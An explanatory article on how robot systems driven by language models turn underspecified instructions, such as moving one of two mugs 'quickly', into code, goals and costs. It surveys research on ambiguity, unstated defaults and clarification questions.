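# Where specification errors enter when natural language instructions become control objectives

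## From a spoken instruction to a motor command

Some robots take spoken or typed instructions in ordinary language, which software converts into the electric currents that turn the robot's joints. The conversion takes several stages because an instruction names objects and outcomes, while a motor needs a number, such as a torque or a target angle, often hundreds of times a second. Each stage must produce something more exact than it received, and where the speaker gave no exact value, some stage must supply one. If that value is wrong, the robot can carry out every later step correctly and still do something nobody wanted.

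Suppose the owner of a one-armed household robot tells it, "Move the mug to the end of the counter, quickly." There are two mugs on the kitchen counter, and one is full of coffee.

### The layers of the chain

If the owner spoke, a speech recogniser first transcribes the words. The sentence then goes to a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing. The model also receives a description of the scene, which may be camera images or a list of detected objects. In this kitchen, the list has two entries labelled "mug". The robot's engineers usually also supply text describing what the robot can do. The model then passes a plan or a program to the next stage.

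A plan is a list of steps: grasp the mug, carry it, set it down. A program puts those steps in a form a computer can run. It calls primitives, which are ready-made robot functions such as picking up a named object. Primitives take arguments: pick(object) needs exactly one object, and place(x, y, z) needs three coordinates. The owner's sentence contains neither, so the layer that writes the program has to choose them.

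Even "carry the mug to this point" does not specify a single motion, since the arm can take infinitely many paths, at any speed its motors allow. The objective layer takes a step of the plan and produces an objective, which is a quantity used to score and rank the possible motions, along with any constraints. A hard constraint is a condition the motion may never violate, such as a limit on joint speed, while a soft penalty worsens the score of a motion that violates a condition but does not rule that motion out.

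The controller receives the objective, the constraints and the latest sensor readings, and computes positions or torques for the joints. Motor electronics turn these into currents. Sensor readings flow back to the controller continuously, and in some systems a summary of them also goes to the language model, which can then revise the plan. The command that reaches the motors is a list of numbers, so any ambiguity in the original instruction has been resolved by then, whether or not anyone considered it.

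### Three routes from language to control

The language model's output differs between systems, and its form determines which later software fills in the rest. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that models write for robots, separates procedural code, which specifies how to act, from declarative specifications, which set a goal or constraint and leave the execution to a planner or controller. The command "avoid the red room", an example from *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), shows the difference. It can be written as a goal, using the short logical formula "not red room", or as actions, using a list of moves (north, north, west and so on) that happens to avoid the room in one particular building.

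In the procedural route, the language model writes an ordinary program, **code that calls primitives**. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) ran such programs, written in Python, on several robots. The program itself specifies the object and sets the numerical values for distance and speed.

**Formal goals for a planner** are declarative. The model writes the desired end state in a language with exact rules, such as PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language) or temporal logic, which adds "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For the mug, the goal might be a formula like on(mug, counter_end). A planner, which is a search program, then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the formula holds. If the planner's representation of the world is accurate, its plan will satisfy the formula, but the planner has no information about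 whether the formula matches what the owner meant.

**Costs and rewards for an optimiser** are declarative too, but they grade outcomes where a formula only accepts or rejects them. A cost is an objective that the optimiser minimises. A simple one for carrying a mug could be

cost = w₁ × (distance of the mug from its target) + w₂ × (speed of the hand)²

added up over every moment of the motion. The weights w₁ and w₂ fix the exchange rate between the two terms. A large w₂ produces slow, smooth carrying, and a small one lets the arm hurry. The owner's "quickly" has to turn up somewhere in this line, perhaps as a smaller w₂ or as a new term for elapsed time, and some layer has to choose how much smaller or how heavy. A reward is the same kind of score with the sign reversed: the optimiser maximises it.

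Two methods can turn such a score into action. Model predictive control (MPC) plans while the robot moves. From the current state, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the best total score over a short stretch ahead, executes the first step, reads the sensors and plans again. Replanning lets it correct for small disturbances, such as a mug slipping a little in the grip. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) joined a language model to a controller of this type. Reinforcement learning instead does the optimising in advance, by training a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The policy is a neural network that training adjusts by trial and error, usually in simulation, towards behaviour that collects more reward. Once training ends, the policy runs without using the reward, so any behaviour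 it learned from a mistake in the reward remains.

Some systems skip the intermediate steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. According to Cohen and colleagues, end-to-end models of this sort need more data and make it harder to explain behaviour or guarantee safety, but they do not restrict what a person can express to a designer's list of symbols. The network's actions still settle details that the instruction leaves open, such as which mug to move and how fast, but there is no program or formula in which an engineer could look up where those choices came from.

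A robot can also use more than one route from instruction to motor command. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise software. Each agent could issue actions directly, write a program to control the robot or train a policy. The agents mostly issued actions directly when they had only the robot's sensors and the simulation paused while they reasoned. They turned to programs when they had access to the simulator's full state, or when the simulation kept running while they reasoned. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 34% of 456 core tasks using only the sensors. The researchers had chosen these tasks for their difficulty. The same instruction may therefore pass through different layers depending on which agent receives it and how much information and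 time that agent has.

### A short history

People gave English commands to robots, or at least to simulated ones, long before language models. Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) described a program that moved toy objects with a simulated hand and eye. It interpreted each sentence using the conversation so far and some knowledge of the toy world, and it asked for clarification when these were not enough. When the user ordered it to grasp "the pyramid" and the scene held several, it replied that it did not understand which one. In 2008 Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues compiled a restricted, structured English into temporal logic and then into robot controllers, so a user who kept to the grammar got a controller that provably matched the translated sentence. Language models removed the need for such a grammar. According to Li and colleagues, in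 2022 they mainly chose steps from skills the robot already had. They later wrote whole programs and, from 2023, rewards and training environments, and in 2026 general-purpose coding agents began to write, run and repair robot programs in a loop. Removing the grammar also removed a safeguard, because a compiler rejects a sentence it cannot translate, while a language model will usually return a runnable program for a sentence with half its details missing.

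### Specification errors and execution errors

A robot hands the pepper to someone who asked for the salt. If its program had "pepper" as the target, this is a specification error, a mismatch between what the person wanted and the goal, program, cost function or reward the system acts on. If the program had "salt" as the target but the camera software mislabelled the jar, it is an execution error, a failure to achieve a correct goal. Dropping the salt would also be an execution error. An error is in the specification if the person would still have been dissatisfied had everything after the written goal worked perfectly.

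Specification errors and execution errors need different fixes. Better cameras and steadier hands reduce execution errors, but they don't correct a wrong goal, and a robot that is better at reaching its goals will also reach wrong ones more reliably.

*The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction in its tests of VLAs. Its "information gap" is the part of a task that an instruction leaves unresolved, and its "execution gap" is the difficulty that remains once the instruction is complete. Even with every action, object and destination spelled out, the best model tested, π0.5, succeeded in only 38% of its attempts at 120 simulated tasks. Another model, π0-FAST, went from 8.2% to 19.5% success on multi-step tasks when it received the same explicit commands one at a time instead of all at once. Many robot failures therefore don't come from misunderstanding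 what the person wanted. But Xu and Wu call an instruction complete when it gives the action, object and destination. Such an instruction can still omit how fast the arm should move or what must not happen along the way, and errors about those are also specification errors.

The share of failures that comes from the specification depends heavily on how carefully someone wrote the instructions. When Wang and colleagues adapted tasks from 26 older test suites, they wrote out every convention that an agent could not infer, so low scores on those tasks should mostly reflect execution. Li and colleagues cite a less clear-cut case, an analysis of failed episodes from a robot coding agent called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of them, the test for success included a condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. The people who wrote the tests share the blame for those failures,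 and the figure comes from one system in simulation, so it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in real kitchens. Still, it shows that a measurable share of failures can occur when an agent satisfies its own reading of a request but not the standard of the person who made it.

### Three kinds of gap

An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more readings in the present scene that call for different actions. "Pick up the apple" is ambiguous when several apples lie on the table. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of when robots should act on an instruction, uses almost the same test. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) also defines ambiguity by the scene as well as the words: "the cup" is clear in a room with one cup but ambiguous in a room with three, "the large chair" is ambiguous if two chairs are large, and the meaning of "to the left of" depends on where the observer stands.

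A missing constraint is a condition the person assumes but does not state. For example, someone who asks a robot to open the window assumes that it will not knock the plant off the sill.

An unstated default is a value that the instruction leaves open and some layer fills in. "Move closer to the table" doesn't specify a distance, but the robot will still stop at a particular one. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) call this vagueness, meaning that a concept has no sharp boundary. They complain, with some justification, that roboticists use these three terms almost interchangeably. They point out that the same command is also ambiguous in a room with several tables, because the robot must determine which table is meant before it can decide how close to get.

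The line between an ambiguity and an unstated default is not always clear. *CATWAY* counts a missing parameter as a source of ambiguity if it has no safe default. This is sensible for a robot that must decide whether to act, because guessing a distance of 30 or 40 centimetres from a table rarely matters, but guessing a dose of medicine does.

An instruction with any of these gaps is underspecified, as is almost every instruction people give each other. That alone is not an error, and a layer that fills the gap with what the speaker had in mind has worked correctly.

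### What the mug instruction leaves open

The owner's sentence has ten words, and a robot cannot carry it out without settling at least the following.

| Left open | Kind of gap | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which mug | Ambiguity | Two objects match, and only one of them can spill |
| Which end of the counter | Ambiguity | Left or right, or perhaps the end nearer the speaker |
| What "quickly" applies to | Ambiguity | Start at once, or move fast after starting |
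| How fast is quick | Unstated default | Top speed, acceleration, total time |
| How far from the edge to stop | Unstated default | A few centimetres decide whether a passing elbow knocks the mug off |
| Whether to lift the mug or slide it | Unstated default | The grasp, the path, and what stands in the way |
| Keep the coffee in the mug | Missing constraint | Tilt and acceleration throughout the motion |
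| Leave other objects where they are | Missing constraint | What happens if something already stands at the end |
| Keep clear of people | Missing constraint | Path and speed whenever someone reaches across |
| How much speed to give up for a lower risk of spilling | Unstated default | The weights in a cost |

The rows are not independent. If the owner means the empty mug, the condition about coffee no longer applies and the arm can move close to its limits. With the full mug, moving faster makes a spill more likely, and the instruction doesn't specify how much speed to give up to keep the counter dry.

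The information needed to settle these points is also spread along the chain. The language model receives the word "quickly" and perhaps a picture of the coffee, but it does not compute the accelerations that would make the coffee spill. The controller computes accelerations but receives no information about the coffee unless a layer above has written it into the objective or the constraints.

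## What people leave out of instructions

The instruction "Move the mug to the end of the counter, quickly" would rarely cause trouble between two people in the same kitchen. The listener would notice which mug the speaker was looking at and assume the coffee should stay in it. A speaker who specified all ten open points would sound odd, or even rude.

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) gave the standard explanation of why people leave things out. He treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which each party expects the other to contribute what their common purpose requires. His first maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the purpose requires, and his second is to be no more informative than that. If someone mending a car needs four screws, they expect a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, since saying too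 much might only waste time, but he noted that it can also mislead hearers, who may look for a special point in the extra information. A person who hears "carry the mug, and don't spill the coffee" may wonder whether they spilled it last time.

How much information a purpose requires depends on what the listener already knows. Linguists use the term common ground for the information that people in a conversation presume they share. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that people cannot begin to coordinate without assuming a vast amount of it. Two people can know the same fact without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other does. If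 she instead emails them together, her visit becomes common ground, and either man can say "when she gets here" to the other and expect him to understand.

A robot that uses a language model may well have much of the same information about kitchens as its owner, since the model's training text covers them extensively. It is more likely to lack facts specific to one household, such as which mug the owner drinks from in the morning. The owner can't tell which facts the robot will use and will probably speak to it as they would to a person, leaving out information that a human listener would have but the robot may not.

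Training users better would not solve this problem. In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) use information theory, the mathematics of how messages carry information, to argue that every efficient communication system will be ambiguous if context is informative about meaning. Words that repeat what the context already supplies take effort and add little.

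Short phrases are also fairly safe between people, because the listener can object. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, a speaker typically offers a simple noun phrase, and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on. If the phrase doesn't work, they repair, expand or replace it until both accept the result. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs hold that the pair are minimising their joint effort. Davies (2006) coded how much effort speakers put into their utterances in task dialogues, and found better support for the view that each speaker minimises their own effort. If Davies is right, a robot's owner won't reliably add a word to make the robot's choice easier. On both accounts, a short phrase works only if the listener speaks up when it fails, and a robot that silently starts moving seems to have understood even when it hasn't.

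### Sorting the gaps

The gaps in an instruction differ in what would fill them.

| What is missing | Example | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "Bring the mug", with two mugs in view | A glance, a pointing hand, an earlier remark |
| Degree | "Quickly", "a bit closer" | A number suited to the object and the person |
| Manner | "Add the sauce" | The recipe, or the cook's habit: all at once or slowly |
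| Place | "Put the plates away" | Where this household keeps its plates |
| Scope and duration | "Wipe the table", "stir the soup" | The purpose, which fixes how much to wipe and when to stop |
| Assumed conditions | "Make a salad" | General knowledge, such as that people wash vegetables first |

An instruction that omits a reference or place is usually ambiguous, because the scene contains a few distinct candidates. An instruction that omits degree, manner or duration relies in most cases on an unstated default, often a value on a continuous scale. The conditions in the last row are missing constraints.

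Sometimes people leave out even the action. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that interprets vague requests using what it has observed of the user. In the paper's example, a university receptionist tells the robot to "assist the student", and the robot suggests escorting the student to the washroom. Another person could have inferred the task from the social setting, earlier dealings with the receptionist, or knowledge of the building.

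"Pick up the cup" is ambiguous only when there is more than one cup, so checking the wording alone can't reveal the problem. The speaker may not notice it either. Someone looking at the cup on the table may have forgotten the one on the shelf behind them, which the robot's camera can see. The robot's list of objects can also omit the second cup, in which case the instruction appears unambiguous from the language model's input.

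### AmbiK and its three types

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a data set of 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks, built around this dependence on the scene. Both tasks in a pair have the same list of objects and nearly the same wording, but one lacks a detail that the other states. In one pair, the robot must chop vegetables and put them in a bowl. The clear task specifies "in a large mixing bowl" and the ambiguous one just "in a mixing bowl", though the kitchen has a large bowl and a small one. The clear tasks average about 26 words and the ambiguous ones about 21, so omitting a few words is enough to make a task ambiguous.

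To make the pairs, the researchers listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items and drew from the list at random to stock 1,000 imaginary kitchens. The language model Mistral wrote a clear task for each kitchen. ChatGPT then rewrote each task in three ambiguous versions, one for each type of ambiguity, and added a clarifying question and its answer. Three members of the team chose the best version and corrected it.

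They call an instruction ambiguous if, in the present environment, at least one step in constructing a plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. Besides instructions with two readings, this includes unstated defaults and missing constraints when a wrong guess would matter.

Ivanova and colleagues considered sorting their tasks by what is missing, as in the table above, and decided against it. A robot may need to ask whether it lacks an object or a place, so those labels do not tell it how to act. They sorted the tasks by the knowledge that would resolve them:

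- **Preferences** (42% of pairs): only the person's own wishes settle the matter, as with the two mixing bowls.
- **Common sense** (42.5%): general knowledge settles it, such as which appliance toasts bread.
- **Safety** (15.5%): knowledge of safety rules settles it, such as which plates can go in a microwave.

Only the first type always calls for a question, because general knowledge can't tell a robot which bowl a stranger wants. The argument for treating the other types differently comes from Grice. If people talk to robots roughly as they talk to each other, they will leave out what any competent listener can supply. Someone who says "make a salad" doesn't mention washing the vegetables, and a person who wants them unwashed is responsible for saying so. Annotators are told to imagine that a stranger gave them the task and to consider whether they would ask. If they wouldn't, the answer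 is common knowledge. For safety tasks, the researchers regard an obvious question as less of a nuisance because mistakes are more serious, though their scoring still counts a question on such a task as an error.

"Always" holds only under the data set's conditions. Each task comes with no earlier instructions, whereas in a real kitchen "put the cup on the table" is clear straight after "bring me the ceramic cup". Each ambiguous task also has exactly one intended answer, which excludes requests like "bring me something sweet", where several answers would do and a clarifying question might only annoy the user. The tasks labelled as common sense sometimes rely on guesses about local custom. In one, the kitchen holds chicken eggs and goose eggs, the instruction is to crack two eggs into the blender, and the expected answer is chicken eggs. Most cooks would guess the same, but Ivanova and colleagues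 acknowledge that their tasks reflect particular cultural norms.

The percentages also don't show how often each type occurs in homes. Good safety examples were the hardest to collect, so annotators looked at the safety version first and kept it whenever it was adequate, even if they preferred another. The pairs are more useful as a test of whether software can tell a clear task from an ambiguous one in the same kitchen. The methods the researchers tried mostly could not do this.

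### What people ask about

People ask for clarification only occasionally. Clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions in which one person instructs another, according to work by Madureira and Schlangen cited by Ivanova and colleagues.

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined what prompts clarification questions. They used 100 written dialogues from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, in which two people cooperate in a block-building game. The "architect" sees the target structure but cannot build, and the "builder" places blocks without seeing the target. Madge and colleagues merged two existing sets of annotations. One marks expressions that could refer to more than one thing, and the other marks questions and what each was about.

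The dialogues contained 40 ambiguous expressions, 24 referring to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the game world. They also contained 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions. The researchers found only one case in which an ambiguous expression lay near the subject of a later clarification question, which suggests that ambiguous references rarely prompted people to ask for clarification.

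Many of the ambiguities were harmless. When an architect writes "that's perfect", it hardly matters whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. In other cases the builder guessed, acted and checked afterwards. One architect referred to "the previous one", which could have meant either of two blocks. The builder chose one, learned that it was wrong, fixed it and wrote "like that?" Builders mostly asked for details the architect had not mentioned, such as the colour of the blocks or which way a row should run. These are missing properties in the table above, and builders asked about them much more than about unclear references.

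Madge and colleagues then gave several language models the same dialogues up to the relevant point. The human builders had asked no questions about the ambiguity in the 16 expressions that concerned the game world. Llama 3.3, the largest model tested, asked five. The older Llama 2 asked none by default, and one or three when prompted to reason step by step. But the prompt required models in the builder's role to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, so the comparison partly measures how well they followed that requirement. Only one person judged whether the questions were relevant, and all the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers did not test whether the questions would have helped.

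The human results are more informative for robot design. They suggest that a robot that asked about every ambiguous word would ask far more questions than people do, often about things that make no difference. But they don't show that robots should act first, as the builders did. A builder in a game can place a block, ask "like that?" and move it with a few clicks if it's wrong, but asking after a robot has spilled coffee is too late to prevent the spill.

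### Preferences that the wording hides

A listener can ask only about gaps it detects, and some preferences are hard to detect from the wording. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) studied this by having 61 online participants type instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Thirty were told that a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file, in no particular order. The other 31 chose their own task.

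After typing an instruction, participants built a list of steps from a menu of robot actions. Software removed any step that a later one implied, such as fetching the ibuprofen before delivering it, but participants could restore these steps. They then marked whether they cared about each remaining action itself or only its result. Finally, they sorted the steps into priority groups to show which sequences they wanted. Steps in the same group could happen in any order.

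Words that signal order, such as "then" or "after", appeared in 76.7% of the instructions from people with a set goal and 22.6% of those from people who chose their own. Li and Porfirio also checked whether the typed wording matched the priority groups. It did for 24 of 28 participants (85.7%) with a set goal and 13 of 30 (43.3%) who chose their own. Real users choose their own tasks, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to the instructions a robot would receive.

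The matching rule was loose in that a participant passed if a single cue word and a fitting group appeared anywhere in their answers. It was also strict, because participants who used no cue word of either kind could not pass, and eight of the 30 in the second group used none. Of the 22 who did, 13 (59%) passed. Li and Porfirio ran the two versions one after the other and did not randomly assign participants to them, so the difference between the groups may have causes other than the set goal. All the tasks were simulated deliveries, and people may instruct a physical robot differently.

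Participants' comments show the reasons behind their preferences. One person with the set goal put the medicine first because patients matter more than files, though the goal specified no order. Another didn't mind which item the robot fetched first because the pharmacy and the nurses' station were close together, which suggests a different floor plan could have changed the answer. A participant with their own task wanted medication to go to the doctor and not directly to a patient, to avoid liability. A "then" in the instruction would reveal none of these reasons, and could equally reflect the order in which the tasks came to mind.

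The step lists, by contrast, included surplus steps. The software cut the lists roughly in half, from an average of 9.5 steps to 4.5 among the 21 people whose steps achieved the set goal, and from 5.9 to 3.1 among those with their own tasks. Surplus steps can do harm because a robot that follows an instruction to go to the patient's room will go there even if it has just passed the patient in the corridor. Yet 40% of the people with their own tasks restored at least one step the software had removed. A robot therefore cannot safely treat every stated detail as a requirement, or discard every detail its planner could have worked out.

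How much people spelled out also depended on what they believed about the robot. One participant left out the route, assuming an autonomous robot would find its own way. Another specified everything, reasoning that people often make mistakes and a robot would make more. A third wasn't sure whether the robot knew where the rooms were, or even who the doctor was.

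## Programs written by a language model

A language model that writes robot code has to turn phrases such as "a bit to the right" into exact distances. Liang and colleagues published many of the prompts for their method, Code as Policies, along with the resulting programs, so a reader can often trace a number to the text it came from. They used OpenAI's Codex, which is long out of date, but robot coding agents in late 2026 still write Python that calls ready-made functions.

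### From a comment to a moving arm

The model receives a prompt, which is the text it will continue. The prompt begins with hints, lines of Python that import the functions available on this robot. For example, get_pos returns an object's position on the table, and put_first_on_second picks up one object and places it on another object or at a given position. These functions do not appear in the model's training data, so their names and the examples below the hints have to show what each function does.

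Each example in the prompt pairs an instruction, written as a Python comment, with code that carries it out. The user's instruction goes at the end as one more comment, and the model continues with code in the style of the examples. Liang and colleagues set the model to pick the most likely continuation, so the same prompt should always yield the same program. They can also add each instruction and its program to the prompt, which lets the user say "undo that" later.

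The program may call functions that do not exist yet. Software parses the code to find them, and the model writes each one using a separate prompt designed for writing functions. If a new function calls other undefined functions, the process repeats until all of them are defined. The model can therefore outline the program first and fill in the details afterwards.

A word in the instruction can also get its meaning several levels down in the program. In one example, the instruction refers to blocks with an area above a threshold. The model defines area as the area of the upright rectangle that the camera software draws around an object, so a pencil lying diagonally counts as a large object.

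Finally, the system checks the text of the program and passes it to Python's exec function, which runs it.

### How "a bit" became ten centimetres

An example in one tabletop prompt moves a purple bowl "toward the left" by adding −0.3 to its horizontal coordinate. When told to move the red block "a bit to the right", the model wrote `target_pos = get_pos('red block') + [0.1, 0]`. When told to use steps of 5 cm, it wrote 0.05, so the numbers are in metres, although the prompt contains no units.

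| Words in the instruction | In the program | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| "toward the left" | −0.3 | The researchers' example in the prompt |
| "toward the right" | 0.3 | The model, after an example with −0.3 for "toward the left" |
| "a bit to the right" | 0.1 | The model |
| "5cm at a time" | 0.05 | The speaker, though the model assumed metres |
| "faster" | a speed of 0.2 | The model, after a program with a speed of 0.1 |
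| "sea-colored block" | 'blue block' | The model, from a list of detected objects |

Liang and colleagues describe values like these as "behavioral commonsense". They argue that a model trained on billions of lines of code and comments can assign a precise number to a vague word and adjust it to the context. The values did fit the instructions, since "a bit" produced a smaller move than an instruction without a qualifier, and "faster" produced a higher speed than before. But common sense only narrows the range of acceptable values, so each number is an unstated default. Five centimetres is also a bit to the right, and a robot that sped up by a tenth would also have obeyed "faster".

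The prompt's author helps to set these defaults, probably unintentionally. In one case, the prompt had a block moving 0.3 "toward the left", and the model then used exactly 0.3 for "toward the right". If the example had used 0.2, the model probably would have too. Liang and colleagues did not vary their examples to test this, so the influence is inferred from the matching numbers. Whoever wrote 0.3 was presumably illustrating a format on a table of a certain size, and moving a mug the same 30 centimetres on a narrow kitchen counter could take it over the edge.

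The examples also fix what direction words mean. In the tabletop programs, "right" means further along the table's horizontal axis, regardless of where the speaker stands. Someone facing the robot from across the table may mean the opposite direction.

A separate call to the model often determines which object a phrase names. The main program contains a line such as parse_obj('the left most block'), and another prompt turns that phrase and the list of detected objects into a name. Splitting the work leaves room for more examples of each kind, but the call that picks the object receives only that phrase from the instruction. If the owner of the two mugs said "move the mug, and mind the coffee", the call would receive "the mug" but not "mind the coffee", the best clue to which mug was meant.

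The real tabletop system could not have represented that kitchen, because it supported only scenes in which every object was unique. Its perception software could not track duplicates from one image to the next. If two objects were both called "mug", the detector could pick one before the language model had a chance to choose between them.

A language model's default values can also end up in the controller. The model wrote a program to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The program pushes the cart according to how far the pole leans and how fast it is falling. Two numbers, called gains, set how strongly it responds to each, and the model set both to 1. This worked because the cart is a toy problem. Liang and colleagues say that harder control tasks may need gains tuned from feedback, which their method could not do. Gains in a program directly determine how it acts, whereas a cost function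 would only make some motions score better than others.

### What the check before execution covers

The system rejects any program that contains an import statement, a special variable whose name begins with two underscores, or a call to exec or eval. Each could let the code use more than the functions provided. An import can load software that deletes files, special variables can expose Python's internals, and exec and eval can run text that the system has not checked.

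The check therefore protects the computer. It has no information about where the counter ends or what is in the mug, so a program that drops the mug on the floor can pass. A stricter check could catch that mistake by comparing each target position with the edges of the counter. It still could not catch a program that moves the wrong mug, because both mugs are legal targets and only the owner's intention determines which one is right.

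Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible and that they cannot tell beforehand whether a program will be correct. The robot has a speech function, which it uses to answer questions such as why it stopped. But in the short prompts that they print in full, every example answers the instruction with code that either carries it out or names an object. A model that continues this pattern is unlikely to write a question instead.

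"Code as Policies" lists things its programs cannot express. The perception functions of the time could not report whether a path was "bumpy", and a prompt could explain only a handful of adjustable parameters. If a user asks for a gentler motion and no function has a parameter for gentleness, the program cannot express the request.

Liang and colleagues demonstrated the generated code on real robots but gave no success rates for those demonstrations. They measured performance on a simulated arm with ten coloured blocks and ten bowls, using 50 trials per task. Some tasks had several steps, such as putting blocks in matching bowls, and others tested geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. They compared the code with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. "Seen" wording could appear in the prompt or the training data. Attributes are details such as an object's colour.

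| Instructions and attributes | Code, multi-step | CLIPort, multi-step | Code, geometry | CLIPort, geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen | 97.2% | 78.8% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Seen instructions, new attributes | 97.6% | 36.8% | 73.3% | 0% |
| Both new | 80.0% | 0% | 62.0% | 0.01% |

These results were striking in 2022, and they explain why so many groups took up the approach. They provide little evidence about defaults, though, because each task had a checkable right answer, and an instruction like "a bit to the right" has none. The code's score on geometry fell from 89.3% to 62.0% as the instructions moved away from the examples, which fits the idea that the model relied heavily on them.

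### What a ready-made function decides

On the real tabletop robot, put_first_on_second moves a suction gripper directly above the object, lowers it until it touches something and switches the suction on. One line of the program therefore determines where to grip, from which direction to approach and when to stop. An engineer made these choices when writing the function, so the language model doesn't make them. They suit plastic toys, but if the object were an open mug of coffee, the suction cup would go into the coffee.

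In March 2026, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured what happens when such functions are missing. They had 12 language models write programs for seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, and ran 100 trials of each task at each level of help. When the model had only one attempt, there were four levels:

- high-level functions, with exact object positions from the simulator
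- the same functions, with positions estimated from camera images
- low-level functions, with examples of how to use them
- the same low-level functions without examples

Average success fell at every step down this list, and programs that crashed account for only part of the fall. The engineers' routines clearly helped, but the levels also differ in perception and documentation, so losing those routines does not explain the whole drop.

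A program can use the high-level functions to get a grasp for the red cube and move the robot to it. With the low-level functions, it must find the cube's pixels in an image, convert them to a position in space, choose among several proposed grasps, set an approach height, and call another function to compute the joint angles. A wrong choice here often causes an execution error, such as the cube slipping. But these choices also determine how the robot treats the object and its surroundings, which a person may care about even when the cube ends up in the right place.

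Low-level functions can also contain defaults. The function that proposes grasps shifts every proposal 12 centimetres along the gripper's axis and normally searches only at depths between 20 centimetres and two metres.

One of the case studies shows how many choices are left to the model. A real robot was given the instruction "place the blue cube on top of the yellow cube" when the blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, with the yellow cube on it and a green one on top. Fu and colleagues call the instruction "linguistically underspecified" because it mentions neither the green cube nor the fact that the blue one is holding up the other two. The instruction does leave open where the green cube should go, but it doesn't need to give the order of the moves, because a planner can work out from the goal and the scene that the green cube has to move first.

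Gemini 3 Pro's program puts the green and yellow cubes 20 centimetres from the tower, on opposite sides, without checking that either spot is free. It approaches each cube from 10 centimetres above, lifts it 20 centimetres, and assumes that cubes are about five centimetres tall. These choices are reasonable on a nearly empty table, but in a kitchen there could be a hob 20 centimetres to the left.

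An advantage over library routines is that readers can see the numbers in the program itself. But the numbers can change from one program to the next, and the comments beside them are not always reliable. In another program from the study, the gap to leave when setting an object down is 1 cm in the comment but 1.5 cm in the code.

Some of these choices become permanent when later programs reuse the code that contains them. Fu and colleagues collected the helper functions from successful programs and had a model pick out the ones that kept recurring, which produced a library of nine functions for later programs to call. One of them selects grasps that come from nearly straight above. That preference worked on the seven test tasks, but programs that call the function will also apply it to objects it doesn't suit, such as a full mug, where a vertical grasp on the rim puts one finger in the drink.

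Programs can replace other defaults with measurements. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding programs that completed the task. In their example, the untrained model wrote a program that set the height for stacking a red cube on a green one at a fixed five centimetres and left out the step of picking up the red cube. After training, the model wrote a program that calculated the height from the sizes of both cubes. Its success rate at stacking on a real robot rose from 12% to 76%. Measurement can supply values that are facts about the scene, but not preferences such as how fast the cubes' owner wants them moved.

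### Agents that check their own work

None of the 12 models in *CaP-X* matched human experts when given one attempt and only low-level functions. The human programs averaged 88.5%. The comparison favoured the humans, because seven of the researchers had written and debugged those programs over many trials, spending two to three weeks on each of the hardest tasks. An agent that could look at the result and try again still equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

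The gap has since closed on these tasks. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., November 2026) describes AMP1, Apple software that lets a general-purpose model control a robot by writing code one step at a time. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, AMP1 succeeded in all 700 trials of the same seven tasks. The paper gives the human-written programs a success rate of 82.6%, lower than the figure in *CaP-X*, but the gap closes with either figure. AMP1 can use new camera images between motions to change its approach, which a finished program cannot do. The simulation also supplied perfect depth readings and paused while the model reasoned. On a physical arm with Claude Opus 5.5, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, but successful trials averaged nearly five minutes, and the arm spent about three-quarters of that time waiting.

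AMP1 normally offers no functions for grasping or placing. The model writes a series of gripper positions, each with an arrival time, so it would have to express a word like "quickly" through those times. The software rejects motions that are out of reach or too fast for the joints, but leaves collision checking to the model.

Bagherieh and colleagues also tested 13 models with and without extra routines that plan and carry out grasps and placements. The routines helped the six weakest models, by up to 17.6 percentage points, and hurt the four strongest, by up to 7.5. They explain that a routine retries a failed grasp internally and returns only whether it succeeded, while a strong model does better when it has information about what went wrong. The advantage of high-level functions in *CaP-X* therefore depended partly on the models of the time. Engineers now have less reason to build their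 own choices into such functions, so more of the defaults will come from the model.

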